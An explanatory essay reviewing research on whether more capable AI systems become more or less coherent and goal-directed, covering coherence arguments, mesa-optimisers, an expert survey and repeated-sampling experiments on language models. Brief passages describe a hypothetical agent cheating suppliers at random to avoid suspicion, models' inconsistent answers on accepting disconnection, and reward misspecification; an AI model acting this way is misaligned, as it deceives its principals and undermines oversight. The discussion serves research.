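Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different problem. He argued that even if capable agents are coherent, it doesn't follow that they are goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out his reasoning: any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function doesn't make an agent goal-directed.

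The first premise relies on the freedom to choose any utility function, which MacDermott and colleagues had to rule out of their measure. Even a robot that only twitches gets a perfect score under a utility function that rewards each twitch.

The same move can make the merchant who trades in circles count as coherent, if the merchant values the sequence of trades and not just the final product. Similarly, travellers pay airlines to take them abroad and back to where they started because they want the holiday. Katja Grace uses the airline example in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) and accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

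Grace nevertheless thinks that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour, though not a logical guarantee of it. An agent that loses things it values has a reason to change. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that this force only affects creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart. It doesn't affect the twitching robot, which has no such preferences.

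Another response is to restrict which utility functions count. Xu and Rivera score a policy's goal-directedness by how many times more likely it is to result from optimising a randomly chosen reward than from picking a policy at random. To estimate this, they generated 10,000 artificial worlds, each with ten states and four actions. They found the best policy for half of them, assigned random policies to the rest, and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. If the classifier gives a policy an 80 per cent chance of being optimised, the policy's score is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4.

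The most useful clue was whether the policy stayed where it was. Optimised policies did this less often and tended to reach states with more onward routes, so a twitching robot would score low. Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned two versions of the language model Llama 2 7B, scoring one on a single word fragment per text and the other on every fragment. A classifier could tell the two versions apart using the network's internal activity, but this falls well short of distinguishing a model that has a goal from one that doesn't.

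Training provides a more practical answer to Shah. If a developer scores a shop agent on its final assets, an agent that pays to trade in circles will score worse than one that doesn't, and training will make circular trading rarer. Some utility function rates circular trading highly, but that won't matter because the developer isn't using that function to score the agent. This answer depends on an assumption about how developers train AI, which doesn't follow from any theorem about preferences.

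### What developers reward and customers buy

Developers train language models on tasks with checkable outcomes, and they increasingly want models that can finish long ones. Evaluators such as METR rank models by the length of task they can complete. A model that loses track of its task halfway through scores poorly in training and drives customers away after release. This selection should favour models that stay on task throughout a run, whether or not money-pump arguments hold.

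The pressure gets much stronger as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of losing track of its task at each step and never recovers. It will finish 90 per cent of ten-step tasks, 37 per cent of hundred-step tasks and fewer than 1 per cent of five-hundred-step tasks. A second agent with a 0.1 per cent chance of losing track at each step will finish 99 per cent of ten-step tasks and 61 per cent of five-hundred-step tasks. A customer might hardly notice the difference on short jobs but would buy the second agent for long ones.

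An agent that often loses track but notices and recovers could do just as well. Developers can get the same result by improving error correction, which determined how far the stock record drifted. Either way, the model has to keep its purpose available in some form, if only in written notes that it rereads.

Grace replies to the argument from usefulness that weakly goal-directed systems may be just as useful. Customers want the shop restocked, the prices kept sensible and the complaints answered. An agent could do all of this all year without consistently ranking every possible outcome, and without wanting anything once the year is over. Many good employees are like this. The economic value of finishing tasks is therefore not automatically a reason to build something that maximises a utility function.

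Competition gives developers a good reason to build agents that pursue an assigned goal well, but much less reason to build agents with a lasting goal of their own. A defender of the selection argument could say that competition will keep pushing developers to improve agents that are already useful. In *MerchantBench*, novice humans made more than three times as much as the best AI agent, so there is still a lot of money to be made from better agents. Some of that improvement would probably come from greater persistence, since several agents stopped acting while useful moves remained. But a shop owner gains nothing if the agent also has a goal of running shops that outlasts the job.

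### One search procedure or many habits

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) examines when training is likely to produce a network that is itself an optimiser, meaning a system that searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on some objective. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser, to distinguish it from the base optimiser, the training algorithm that produced it.

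Capability might make behaviour more unified partly because search can be a compact way to store good behaviour. Consider a delivery agent in a town with 1,000 junctions. It could memorise which way to turn for every combination of current junction and destination, which takes 999,000 entries. Or it could store a map and a short program that searches it for routes. If four streets leave each junction, the map has only 4,000 entries. In a town with 100 junctions, the figures are 9,900 and 400, so the saving is much greater in the larger town.

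Training often favours simpler solutions, and developers sometimes encourage this by penalising large parameter values. If a network has room for a search procedure but not for all the separate habits a task needs, training is more likely to find the search procedure. The route-finder is also more goal-directed. When a street closes, it can work out new routes after changing one fact on its map, while the agent with the memorised turns may need to replace thousands of entries.

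This is also a reason to doubt that capability and internal complexity rise together. The agent that plans its routes can do more than the agent that memorises them, but it may encode fewer separate tendencies. If training produces general procedures like this as models improve, a more capable network could be simpler in this sense, which is the one that matters for the hot mess hypothesis.

Large capacity weakens the pressure to compress. A network with room for a million entries can memorise the turns, especially if its training covers almost every journey. Search is also slower than recalling a memorised turn, since a route-finder may have to examine hundreds of junctions before it moves. Rewarding quick answers may therefore favour habits. Large networks could well contain both, with habits for common journeys and search for unusual ones.

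Greater capacity doesn't completely remove the pressure to learn search rather than memorise, because training examples are limited. If an agent practises only a tenth of the possible journeys, memorised turns won't help with most of the others, however large the network is. The case for search is therefore strongest when tasks vary widely and good performance depends on handling new ones, and weakest when a huge network repeatedly practises the same narrow range of tasks.

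### Which kind of coherence the arguments support

Money pumps are a reason to expect an agent's preferences to be coherent, to the extent that exploitable preferences really do lead to losses and the agent has no easier way to protect itself. They aren't a reason to expect the same preferences in every run. Suppose a merchant picked one of the six rankings at random at the start of each run and kept to it until the end. The merchant would never pay to trade in a circle within a run, but would favour different products in different runs.

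The contract argument supports preference coherence for a group as a whole. It also supports internal unity, because members who have signed a contract stop blocking changes that would benefit all of them.

Selection for long tasks mainly favours persistence within a run. It favours consistency across runs only where customers pay for a reliable result, and even then an agent could reach the same result by a different route each time.

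Compression supports goal-directedness and a kind of internal unity in which many tasks share one planner. It doesn't imply that the planner always has the same goal. A route-finder, for example, works equally well for any destination.

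## A survey of expert judgement on intelligence and coherence

Theory gives reasons to expect either answer. In March 2023, Sohl-Dickstein sought some evidence by asking 14 scientists he knew to help with a survey on whether people judge more intelligent things to be less coherent. He measured opinions because neither property has an accepted objective definition, and because arguments about dangerous superintelligence rely on the same loose concepts.

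### How the survey worked

Four of the scientists listed 60 entities in total, each covering one category: machine learning models of varied ability, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five raters then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. One scientist both listed the organisms and rated intelligence, so 14 people took part.

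All the participants had a PhD or were working towards one, and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or, most commonly, both. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell them his hypothesis. He shuffled the entities for each rater, and nobody rated both intelligence and coherence, so no one had a reason to think about how the two properties were related. Other people wrote the lists of entities, which kept him from choosing ones that suited his theory.

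He told the intelligence raters to judge an entity's capability and, as far as possible, to ignore how effectively the entity used it. The coherence raters got one question phrased in three ways:

- How well does trying to optimise "a single fixed utility function" explain the entity's behaviour?
- How well does its behaviour fit a self-consistent set of goals?
- To what degree is it free of self-undermining behaviour?

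For machine learning models, they had to consider how the model behaves in use and ignore its behaviour during training.

Nobody rated how complex the entities were, so the survey is evidence about complexity only if more intelligent entities are also more complex, as the hot mess hypothesis assumes.

### What the raters thought

Sohl-Dickstein averaged each entity's position across the raters. For living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike, the entities one group judged more intelligent tended to be those the other group judged less coherent. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the relationship as strong for creatures and models and moderate for organisations. Raters placed the US Congress among the least coherent organisations.

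The evidence about people is weaker. Sohl-Dickstein reports that they follow the same pattern, but his graph plots them with other living creatures. If raters consider people in general both smarter and messier than animals, that graph will slope downwards even if there is no trend among people. The scientist who listed the people was also uncomfortable naming anyone widely seen as stupid, so the list included only people of about average intelligence or above. One reader who looked at the human points alone thought they gave the hypothesis little support.

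Raters also considered machine learning models far less coherent than living creatures at the same judged intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution might explain this, because extra intelligence only persists in a species if the animals use it to survive and reproduce. He adds that something similar might be true of institutions, in which case the longest-lasting ones should be more coherent than others of equal intelligence.

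But the gap could also appear if raters underestimated the models' intelligence. By one reader's count, only two of the five intelligence raters placed GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, above an oak tree. If a model is as intelligent as a crow but raters place it level with an ant, it will look less coherent on the graph than other things with the same intelligence rating, even if it is exactly as coherent as a crow. Sohl-Dickstein warns against reading much into comparisons between categories. At least one rater put every organisation above every individual person only because organisations are made of people.

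### Disagreement about coherence

Sohl-Dickstein measured agreement by calculating the rank correlation between each pair of raters who had judged the same property. A rank correlation is 1 if two people put everything in the same order, 0 if their orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The intelligence raters largely agreed, even about entities from different categories, but the coherence raters often ranked the entities very differently from one another.

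He argues that the main result holds despite this disagreement because the standard errors, which estimate the uncertainty in each average, are smaller than the effect. He also says the disagreement should make us suspicious about what the coherence question measured.

The standard errors can't remove that suspicion. If the six coherence raters put a company in positions 5, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 55, they would agree about almost nothing, but the average would be 30 with a standard error of only about 8 places. The standard error measures roughly how much the average would change with six new raters from the same pool, which doesn't show whether the original six were answering the same question.

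A minority of raters could even produce the whole trend. Suppose two of the six took "coherent" to mean "simple" and ranked the entities in exactly the reverse order of intelligence, while the other four ranked them at random. The random rankings would partly cancel out, and the average coherence ranking would typically have a strong correlation with intelligence, about −0.7, even though four of the six raters saw no relationship. The raters may not have ranked the entities this way, but the trend in the averages doesn't rule it out.

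### What the coherence question measured

The question combines preference coherence with internal unity, and none of its phrasings asks about consistency across runs or persistence within a run.

The phrasings can also give opposite answers. A city council can pursue complicated goals consistently, but someone looking for a single fixed utility function would probably rank it below a thermostat. A man who joins a gym every January and quits every March has a simple goal but keeps undermining it. If raters treated complicated goals as incoherent, they would have ranked intelligent entities low on coherence whether or not those entities undermined their own goals.

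Intelligent entities are also harder to understand. Sohl-Dickstein raises this problem himself, suggesting that crows might be just as coherent as sea anemones but seem less so because we understand fewer of their actions. Anemones rarely do anything hard to interpret, but if a crow drops a nut on a road and flies away, an observer may think it is wasting food when it is waiting for a car to crack the shell.

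One reader suggested that the raters were really judging how simply each entity could be described. For example, an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water won't pull the lever when it needs water, but a rat could learn to. The rat is therefore more goal-directed, but the tree is easier to describe and so might seem more coherent. The problem is worse for some of the machine learning models, such as ResNet-18, a network that labels photographs, because it's hard to say what it would mean for such a program to have consistent goals.

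The raters may still have noticed real incoherence. Congress does pass laws that work against one another, and a large organisation has more opportunities to act inconsistently than a small one. But the combined question makes it impossible to tell how much of the result came from raters noticing such conflicts and how much from the difficulty of describing complicated things.

### Who took part and what they ranked

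Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and its results "suggestive rather than definitive", because it pools the subjective judgements of a small group with similar backgrounds. The coherence scores for all sixty points on the graph come from the same six people. They weren't told the hypothesis, so they couldn't try to confirm it, but their scores could still reflect assumptions they shared as researchers in the same fields, such as a habit of thinking of simple systems as optimisers.

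The trend's appearance in three categories is also weaker evidence than it would be if three separate groups of experts had each found it in their own field. The same people ranked everything, so a shared tendency to see simple things as coherent would produce the trend in all three categories.

The choice of entities could also create a negative relationship between intelligence and coherence. People and organisations usually become well known because they are good at something, which takes some mixture of the two. Suppose each organisation scores 1, 2 or 3 on each property, all nine combinations are equally common, and an organisation becomes famous only if its total is at least 4.

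| Intelligence | Coherence scores among famous organisations | Average coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |

Intelligence and coherence are unrelated across all organisations, but among the famous ones, the more intelligent are less coherent. Selecting for fame could also affect the lists of people and models, since Sohl-Dickstein asked for well-known examples of both. It explains the result for animals and plants less well, because they don't become familiar to us by being intelligent or coherent.

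Another objection is that the entities arose in different ways. A reader commenting on *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues that the survey's trend isn't compelling evidence about future AI because AI is developed so differently from how humans and animals arose. The objection could also apply to firms, which people set up for a purpose and which can go bankrupt if they pursue it badly. Neither evolution nor a market resembles training a network on text and then rewarding it for finishing tasks, so a trend among animals or companies might not hold for language models.

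The trend among machine learning models avoids this objection and is the most relevant of the three. But the models were different kinds of system, including the Go program AlphaGo, image classifiers and language models, rather than increasingly capable versions of one kind. They differed in purpose as much as in ability. The survey also predates the agents in *MerchantBench*, so its raters judged systems with far less practice at long tasks.

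Even if the trend is real, it might not continue. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges that sufficiently intelligent entities might examine their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent, as people perhaps do when they form organisations with a mission. He suggests watching for intelligence and coherence to start rising together, and treating that as a warning sign. A survey of existing entities can't show whether this will happen.

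### The same rankings in 2026

Hägele and colleagues present the survey again in *The Hot Mess of AI*, alongside their experiments on language models. They reused the 2023 rankings without recruiting new raters, so this isn't a replication. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* calls their treatment of the survey as a separate line of evidence "unserious".

Hägele and colleagues also reversed the coherence ranks and labelled the result "error-incoherence". The raters never saw repeated answers to the same question, so their rankings can't measure error-incoherence in the sense used in the experiments. The shared label makes the survey and the experiments look like measurements of the same thing.

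There appears to be no published replication with new raters. Sohl-Dickstein released the anonymised rankings and his analysis code, so others can check his calculations, but testing whether other people would give similar rankings would require a new survey.

### What a better study would need

Sohl-Dickstein suggests improvements including more raters from a wider range of backgrounds, more entities, and a public commitment to the hypotheses and statistical tests before rating starts. He would also replace the sorting task with comparisons between pairs, such as whether an ostrich or an ant is smarter. Sixty entities form 1,770 pairs, but each person could judge as few as they liked and choose only subjects they knew.

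Researchers could turn those choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. On the usual scale, a lead of 200 points means that about 76 per cent of people would choose the higher-scoring entity. Unlike a rank, such a score means the same thing whatever else is in the list.

More raters won't help much if they interpret "coherence" differently, so Sohl-Dickstein proposes deliberately varying the definition. For example, a researcher could randomly assign each rater one of the three phrasings. If smarter entities scored lower for having one utility function but not for avoiding self-sabotage, the original result would probably reflect complicated goals. If they scored lower on both, it would be much better evidence for the hot mess hypothesis.

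Replacing opinions with measurements would be better still. Sohl-Dickstein suggests measuring intelligence by IQ for people, brain size adjusted for body size for animals, and parameter count or training compute for models. Coherence is harder to measure. For animals and organisations, he proposes measuring how much of a scarce resource, such as food or staff time, goes to activities unrelated to the animal's survival and reproduction or the organisation's mission. This still requires judging which activities are unrelated. If 20 of a charity's 100 employees raise funds and the rest work directly on its mission, the charity wastes either none or a fifth of its staff time, depending on whether fundraising counts as part of the mission.

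For machine learning models, he suggests testing how much performance changes with small changes to the task or to the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. Hägele and colleagues later did something similar by giving the same model the same question many times. Their method doesn't rely on human judgement of coherence, but it measures consistency across runs, which the survey did not cover.

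## Repeated-sampling experiments on the errors of language models

Researchers can ask a language model the same question as many times as they like, which they can't do with a crow or a government. Hägele and colleagues used this to measure coherence instead of relying on opinions about it. In the summer of 2025, they gave several models the same tasks at least 30 times each and measured how much the errors differed between attempts. Their results are evidence only about how consistent a model's errors are across runs. They don't show whether a model kept to one purpose during a run or whether its preferences fit a single ranking.

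### Thirty attempts at every task

The main experiments used four sets of tasks, each with a target that defines what counts as an error.

| Task set | What the model does | Target |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | The correct option |
| MMLU | Answers general-knowledge questions | The correct option |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs faults in real software | Code that passes every test |
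| Model-written evaluations | Answers questions about itself, such as whether it would accept being switched off | The answer labelled as safe |

The leading models in the study were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which reason at length before they answer. To compare models of different sizes, the researchers used the Qwen3 family and checked the results on Gemma 3 and Llama 3. All of these models are now well behind the best current models.

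On GPQA and MMLU, each model answered every question 30 times, three times with each of ten sets of example questions in the prompt. The variation in its answers therefore comes partly from the examples and partly from the random choice of words. On SWE-bench, every model attempted each of the 500 repairs 30 times.

Statisticians usually define bias and variance over repeated training runs, each on fresh data. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and had it attempt each task repeatedly.

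### Bias and variance in a single question

Suppose the right answer to a four-option question is A, and a model chooses A in 40 per cent of its runs, B in 30 per cent and C in 30 per cent. We can write the right answer as (1, 0, 0, 0) and an answer of B as (0, 1, 0, 0). The squared distance between them is 1 + 1 = 2, so each wrong answer has an error of 2 and each right answer has an error of 0. The average error is:

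error = 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

The model's average answer is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0). Its squared distance from the right answer is the squared bias, and the rest of the error is variance:

bias² = (1 − 0.4)² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.54

variance = 1.2 − 0.54 = 0.66

error-incoherence = 0.66 ÷ 1.2 = 0.55

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0. Between these cases, the score depends on both how common the wrong answers are and how widely they are spread. The first three models below each answer correctly 40 per cent of the time.

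| Share of runs choosing A (right), B, C, D | bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 60%, 0%, 0% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 40%, 30%, 30%, 0% | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 0%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers score a set of questions by dividing the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors, so a question that a model often gets wrong counts for more than one it rarely misses. On SWE-bench, they treat each software test as a separate pass or fail and apply the same squared-error calculation.

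Hägele and colleagues' main measure for multiple-choice questions replaces squared distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the main results, the leading models stated a probability for every option instead of choosing one. The error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right option, so a probability of 0.9 gives an error of 0.11 and 0.5 gives an error of 0.69. They report similar trends with squared distance and KL divergence.

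### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by a model's average reasoning length and divided them into groups of equal size. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on GPQA and the safety questions. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of every size had nearly the same error-incoherence at a given length, although the larger ones got more questions right. On SWE-bench, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions the model took, and o3-mini's started lowest and rose fastest.

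Models reason longer about harder questions, so this pattern could come from difficulty alone. To check, the researchers compared attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at each GPQA question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer attempts were substantially more scattered. They found a similar result on SWE-bench when they split attempts by number of actions.

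This rules out the possibility that the longer group contained harder questions. But one reader of the paper pointed out that the questions could still explain the result. Perhaps a short argument can plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one can lead to any of them. If so, longer attempts would give more scattered answers no matter who did the reasoning, and the result would be little evidence about language models in particular.

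Another possibility is that models reason longer because an attempt has already gone wrong. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies whether models' own values distort their numerical estimates, describes a similar problem of interpretation. In Claude Opus 4.7, longer reasoning went with less distortion on 8 of 9 questions. But the researchers warn against concluding that it prevents distortion, because the model's initial estimate may have affected both the length of its reasoning and the distortion in its final answer.

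A better test of whether long reasoning scatters a model's errors is to make the model reason for longer, using a setting called a reasoning budget. When Hägele and colleagues raised the budget on GPQA, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning itself scattered the errors, error-incoherence should have risen. It seems more likely that models reason for an unusually long time when an attempt is already going badly.

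The researchers suspect that larger budgets help models notice mistakes and backtrack. As a sign of this, they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning. The count had no clear relationship with error-incoherence on GPQA, but on MMLU, more frequent use of the word went with more scattered errors.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a related pattern within single runs. Among agents that failed at their task, 0.43 per cent of the quarter with the least dense reasoning contradicted themselves (roughly 15 of 3,479), compared with 1.89 per cent of the quarter with the densest reasoning (roughly 65 of 3,445). The rate did not rise steadily with density, as it was higher in the second quarter than in the third. Agents that give more reasons also have more opportunities to contradict themselves.

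### Answers in the model's own words

For some of the safety questions, the researchers removed the answer options and let the models reply freely. There was no single correct reply, so they couldn't calculate bias. They used another model to turn each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the reply's meaning, and measured how spread out the embeddings were. The spread generally increased with reasoning length.

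However, two replies can have different embeddings and still agree. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) collected 20 replies to each of 175 questions. They used a language model to sort the replies by whether they contradicted one another, which gave an average of 1.5 positions per question. Grouping the same replies by their embeddings gave 6.3 clusters. The embedding model and questions were different from those above, but the gap suggests that much of the spread in free replies does not reflect disagreement.

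The multiple-choice version gives clearer evidence of real inconsistency. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposing answers on almost every attempt. Hägele and colleagues chose this example because it was among the most variable in the set.

### Averaging several answers

To measure how much combining answers reduces variance, Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. With squared error, averaging E answers divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts. In the example above, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 0.66 to 0.066 and error-incoherence from 0.55 to 0.11.

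The model would still seem to have a large systematic error of 0.54, because its average answer gives A a weight of only 0.4. But a user who took the most common of many answers would almost always get A, which is correct. Whether an error counts as systematic therefore depends partly on how the user combines the answers.

### Larger models on easy and hard questions

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate on every group, and accuracy improved fastest with size on the hardest questions. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the researchers call the trend on the hardest questions noisy.

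Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise as the model improves if squared bias falls faster than variance. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5, and a model ten times larger has a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.4. The total error falls from 1 to 0.65, but error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.62. The larger model has higher error-incoherence even though it is more accurate and less variable.

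Larger Gemma 3 models also had higher error-incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions, but larger Llama 3 models did not. Both comparisons are complicated by how the researchers handled answers that the software couldn't read. They treated each one as an equal probability for every option, which affects the squared and logarithmic measures differently. Across the Qwen3 results, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

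### Why rare errors look incoherent

The main objection to the measure is that an accurate model can score high simply because it is accurate. A question with two options shows why. Hägele and colleagues don't give the following formula, but it follows from the squared-error definition. If a model is wrong in a share e of its runs, its average answer is (1 − e, e), so:

error = 2e

bias² = e² + e² = 2e²

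variance = 2e − 2e² = 2e(1 − e)

error-incoherence = 2e(1 − e) ÷ 2e = 1 − e

| Share of runs that are wrong (e) | bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.99 |

The error-incoherence score doesn't depend on why the model was wrong. A shop agent might be determined to cheat its suppliers but do so in only one run in a hundred, chosen at random, to avoid suspicion. Its error-incoherence on whether to pay a supplier would be 0.99, the same as that of an honest agent that misreads one invoice in a hundred.

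For a set of two-option questions, error-incoherence is the chance that a randomly chosen error would be corrected if the model were asked the same question again. Even an accurate model can score low on a whole set. If the agent always cheated one particular supplier out of a hundred and always paid the rest, its error-incoherence would be 0, because a second attempt would never fix the error.

The formula applies directly to each software test in SWE-bench, because the code either passes or fails, but not to the KL measure when models state probabilities. For example, a model that gives the right option a probability of 0.99 in every run makes a small error that never varies, so its error-incoherence is 0.

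This arithmetic weakens the finding about size much more than the finding about reasoning length. Larger models make fewer errors, which by itself tends to raise their error-incoherence. But models are less accurate on the questions they reason about longest, and that alone should lower error-incoherence on those questions. It rose instead, so the dependence on accuracy can't explain the finding about reasoning length.

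The fall in error-incoherence on easy questions also contradicts the formula, but mistakes in the answer key could produce it. Suppose the key is wrong for 2 of 100 easy two-option questions. A small model that gives the true answer in 95 per cent of runs has an error-incoherence of 0.70. A larger model that always gives the true answer has an error-incoherence of 0, because it is marked wrong only on those two questions and gives the same answer to each in every run. Hägele and colleagues assume that the key has no such mistakes.

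### The same data measured in other ways

Graham and colleagues found a more serious problem in the data that Hägele and colleagues used to compare model sizes. These models answered with a single letter, which the KL measure treats as a probability of 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Because the logarithm of 0 is not finite, the software replaces the 0 with one in a trillion, which gives each wrong answer an error of about 27.6.

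The KL measure also uses a geometric mean, found by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities. With values this extreme, the mean puts nearly all its weight on the model's most common answer. If that answer is right, the bias almost disappears and the measure counts nearly all the error as variance. Graham and colleagues derive an approximation:

error-incoherence ≈ share of runs that differ from the most common answer ÷ share of runs that are wrong

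They tested this with invented sets of nine answers, which they scored using the original study's code.

| How the nine answers fell | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight right, one wrong | 1.000 |
| Four right, three on one wrong option and two on another | 0.997 |
| Three right, three on each of two wrong options | 0.940 |
| One right, eight on the same wrong option | 0.125 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine therefore scores higher than one that chooses evenly among three options. The earlier example, with answers split 40, 30 and 30 per cent, has an error-incoherence of 0.55 by squared error but about 0.99 by this measure.

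The same problem affects whole sets of questions, where a larger model can be much more consistent than a small one and still score as less coherent. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to five of ten questions and is right 80 per cent of the time on the others. It departs from its usual answer in 10 per cent of runs and is wrong in 60 per cent, so its error-incoherence is about 0.17. A larger model always gives the same wrong answer to one question and is right 95 per cent of the time on the other nine. It departs from its usual answer in 4.5 per cent of runs and is wrong in 14.5 per cent, so its error-incoherence is about 0.31.

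Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original answers:

- Answer entropy is a standard measure of how evenly the answers are spread across the options.
- Self-disagreement is how often two answers to the same question differ.
- Flip rate is how often an answer differs from the model's most common one.
- Lapse rate is how often a model gets a question wrong when it usually gets it right.

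In the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest, both on the hardest fifth of MMLU questions and on GPQA. But error-incoherence on those MMLU questions was higher for the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than for the smallest.

The new measures describe the total amount of variation, so these results don't contradict the claim that variance makes up a growing share of the error. Hägele and colleagues themselves found that variance falls as models grow. When asked a hard question twice, the largest model in each family is more likely than the smallest to give the same answer. So these experiments suggest that larger models are more coherent, in the ordinary sense of being consistent across runs.

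Hägele and colleagues found similar trends with squared error, which avoids the most extreme of these scores. But squared error still depends on accuracy, as the two-option formula shows, so it can't establish that the rise on hard questions reflects more than the larger models making fewer mistakes.

### What the authors conceded

In the original abstract of their paper, Hägele and colleagues stated that larger, more capable models are "more incoherent than smaller models" in several settings. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, published soon after, argues that this wording uses a narrow technical definition of incoherence while suggesting the ordinary meaning. By the technical definition, a broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything is perfectly coherent.

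One of the paper's authors agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. He noted that coherence could also mean making few errors, or making errors that are consistent with one another within a single run, and that the study had measured neither. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post, which he called sloppy, and said the team had written the post much more hastily than the paper. The team changed its term to "error incoherence" in the post and in much of the paper.

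Another objection in the critical essay is that the paper emphasizes its results selectively. In most comparisons between model sizes, coherence stayed the same or improved with size. For example, as Gemma 3 models got larger, their error-incoherence fell on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

Sohl-Dickstein replied that the balance of evidence depends on how the experiments are weighted. Of the three kinds of evidence in the paper's main comparison, he counted two as clearly linking intelligence with incoherence and one as mixed. But only the mixed one tested language models of different sizes; the other two were the 2023 survey and an experiment with small networks trained to imitate an optimiser. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, which fits the language-model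 evidence better than the original abstract did.

Another criticism is that a systematic error doesn't have to come from a wrong goal. A small model might always name Sydney as the capital of Australia because it has learned something false. The measure counts this as bias, just as it would count a deliberate lie repeated in every run. Sohl-Dickstein said he found the critic's distinction between lack of ability and lack of propensity confusing. The distinction matters because Hägele and colleagues use bias to stand for the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. On science questions, most bias probably comes from ignorance or misunderstanding, so a fall in bias as models grow is weak evidence that they are becoming less likely to pursue unintended goals.

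Training on a poorly chosen score could also create bias that greater capability wouldn't remove. If a developer rewards a shop agent for its number of sales when the owner wants profit, a more capable agent would sell at a loss more reliably. The researchers believe their tasks had no serious problem of this kind, but they expect such a problem, where it exists, to dominate the errors of very capable models.

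### When varying the answer is sensible

A commenter on the critical essay pointed out that the best strategy is sometimes to act at random. In rock-paper-scissors, a good opponent can exploit any predictable pattern, so a skilled player picks randomly among the three moves with equal probability. A measure that compared every move with one correct answer would count much of this skilled play as incoherence. Writers also often want a model to produce different ideas on different attempts.

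This limits how far the results on GPQA and MMLU apply to negotiation, security or creative work. It doesn't undermine the results themselves, because each question in those benchmarks has one correct option and choosing at random gains nothing. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined target and that open-ended goals are much harder to study this way.

Some of the variation also comes from temperature, a user-controlled setting that determines how often a model chooses a word other than the most probable one. The researchers ran Qwen3 at a temperature of 0.6. At 0, the model would give nearly the same answer whenever it received the same prompt. Most of its errors would then count as bias, unless different examples in the prompt changed the answer. Error-incoherence could therefore fall sharply with no change to the network.

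### Newer models and contradictory answers

No one appears to have repeated the experiments on error incoherence with the leading models of 2026. The closest test is Graham and colleagues' main experiment, which included Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4 among 16 models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They asked each of their 175 questions 20 times and used Claude Opus 4.8 to sort the answers into groups that contradicted one another.

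A model may change its answer without being incoherent if the question is ambiguous and the model reads it differently each time, or if the model has no preference between the options. To exclude these cases, the researchers chose short, clear questions with high stakes or an obviously better answer, such as whether it is safe to drive after four beers. The models could answer in their own words, and a model that always replied that a question was unclear would count as consistent.

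The 16 models rarely contradicted themselves. The effective number of positions per question averaged 1.06, where 1 means that all of a model's answers took the same position and 2 means that they were split evenly between two. Individual models took a single position on 71 to 94 per cent of questions. A much smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed with the main judge 92 per cent of the time about whether a set of answers contained more than one position.

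These results don't settle whether longer reasoning makes errors more scattered, because the researchers turned reasoning off for most of the models that offered it and chose questions that should be easy for a sensible model. They also say that a low score doesn't prove a model is coherent. The results do suggest that some of the inconsistency reported elsewhere comes from unclear questions or choices that don't matter.

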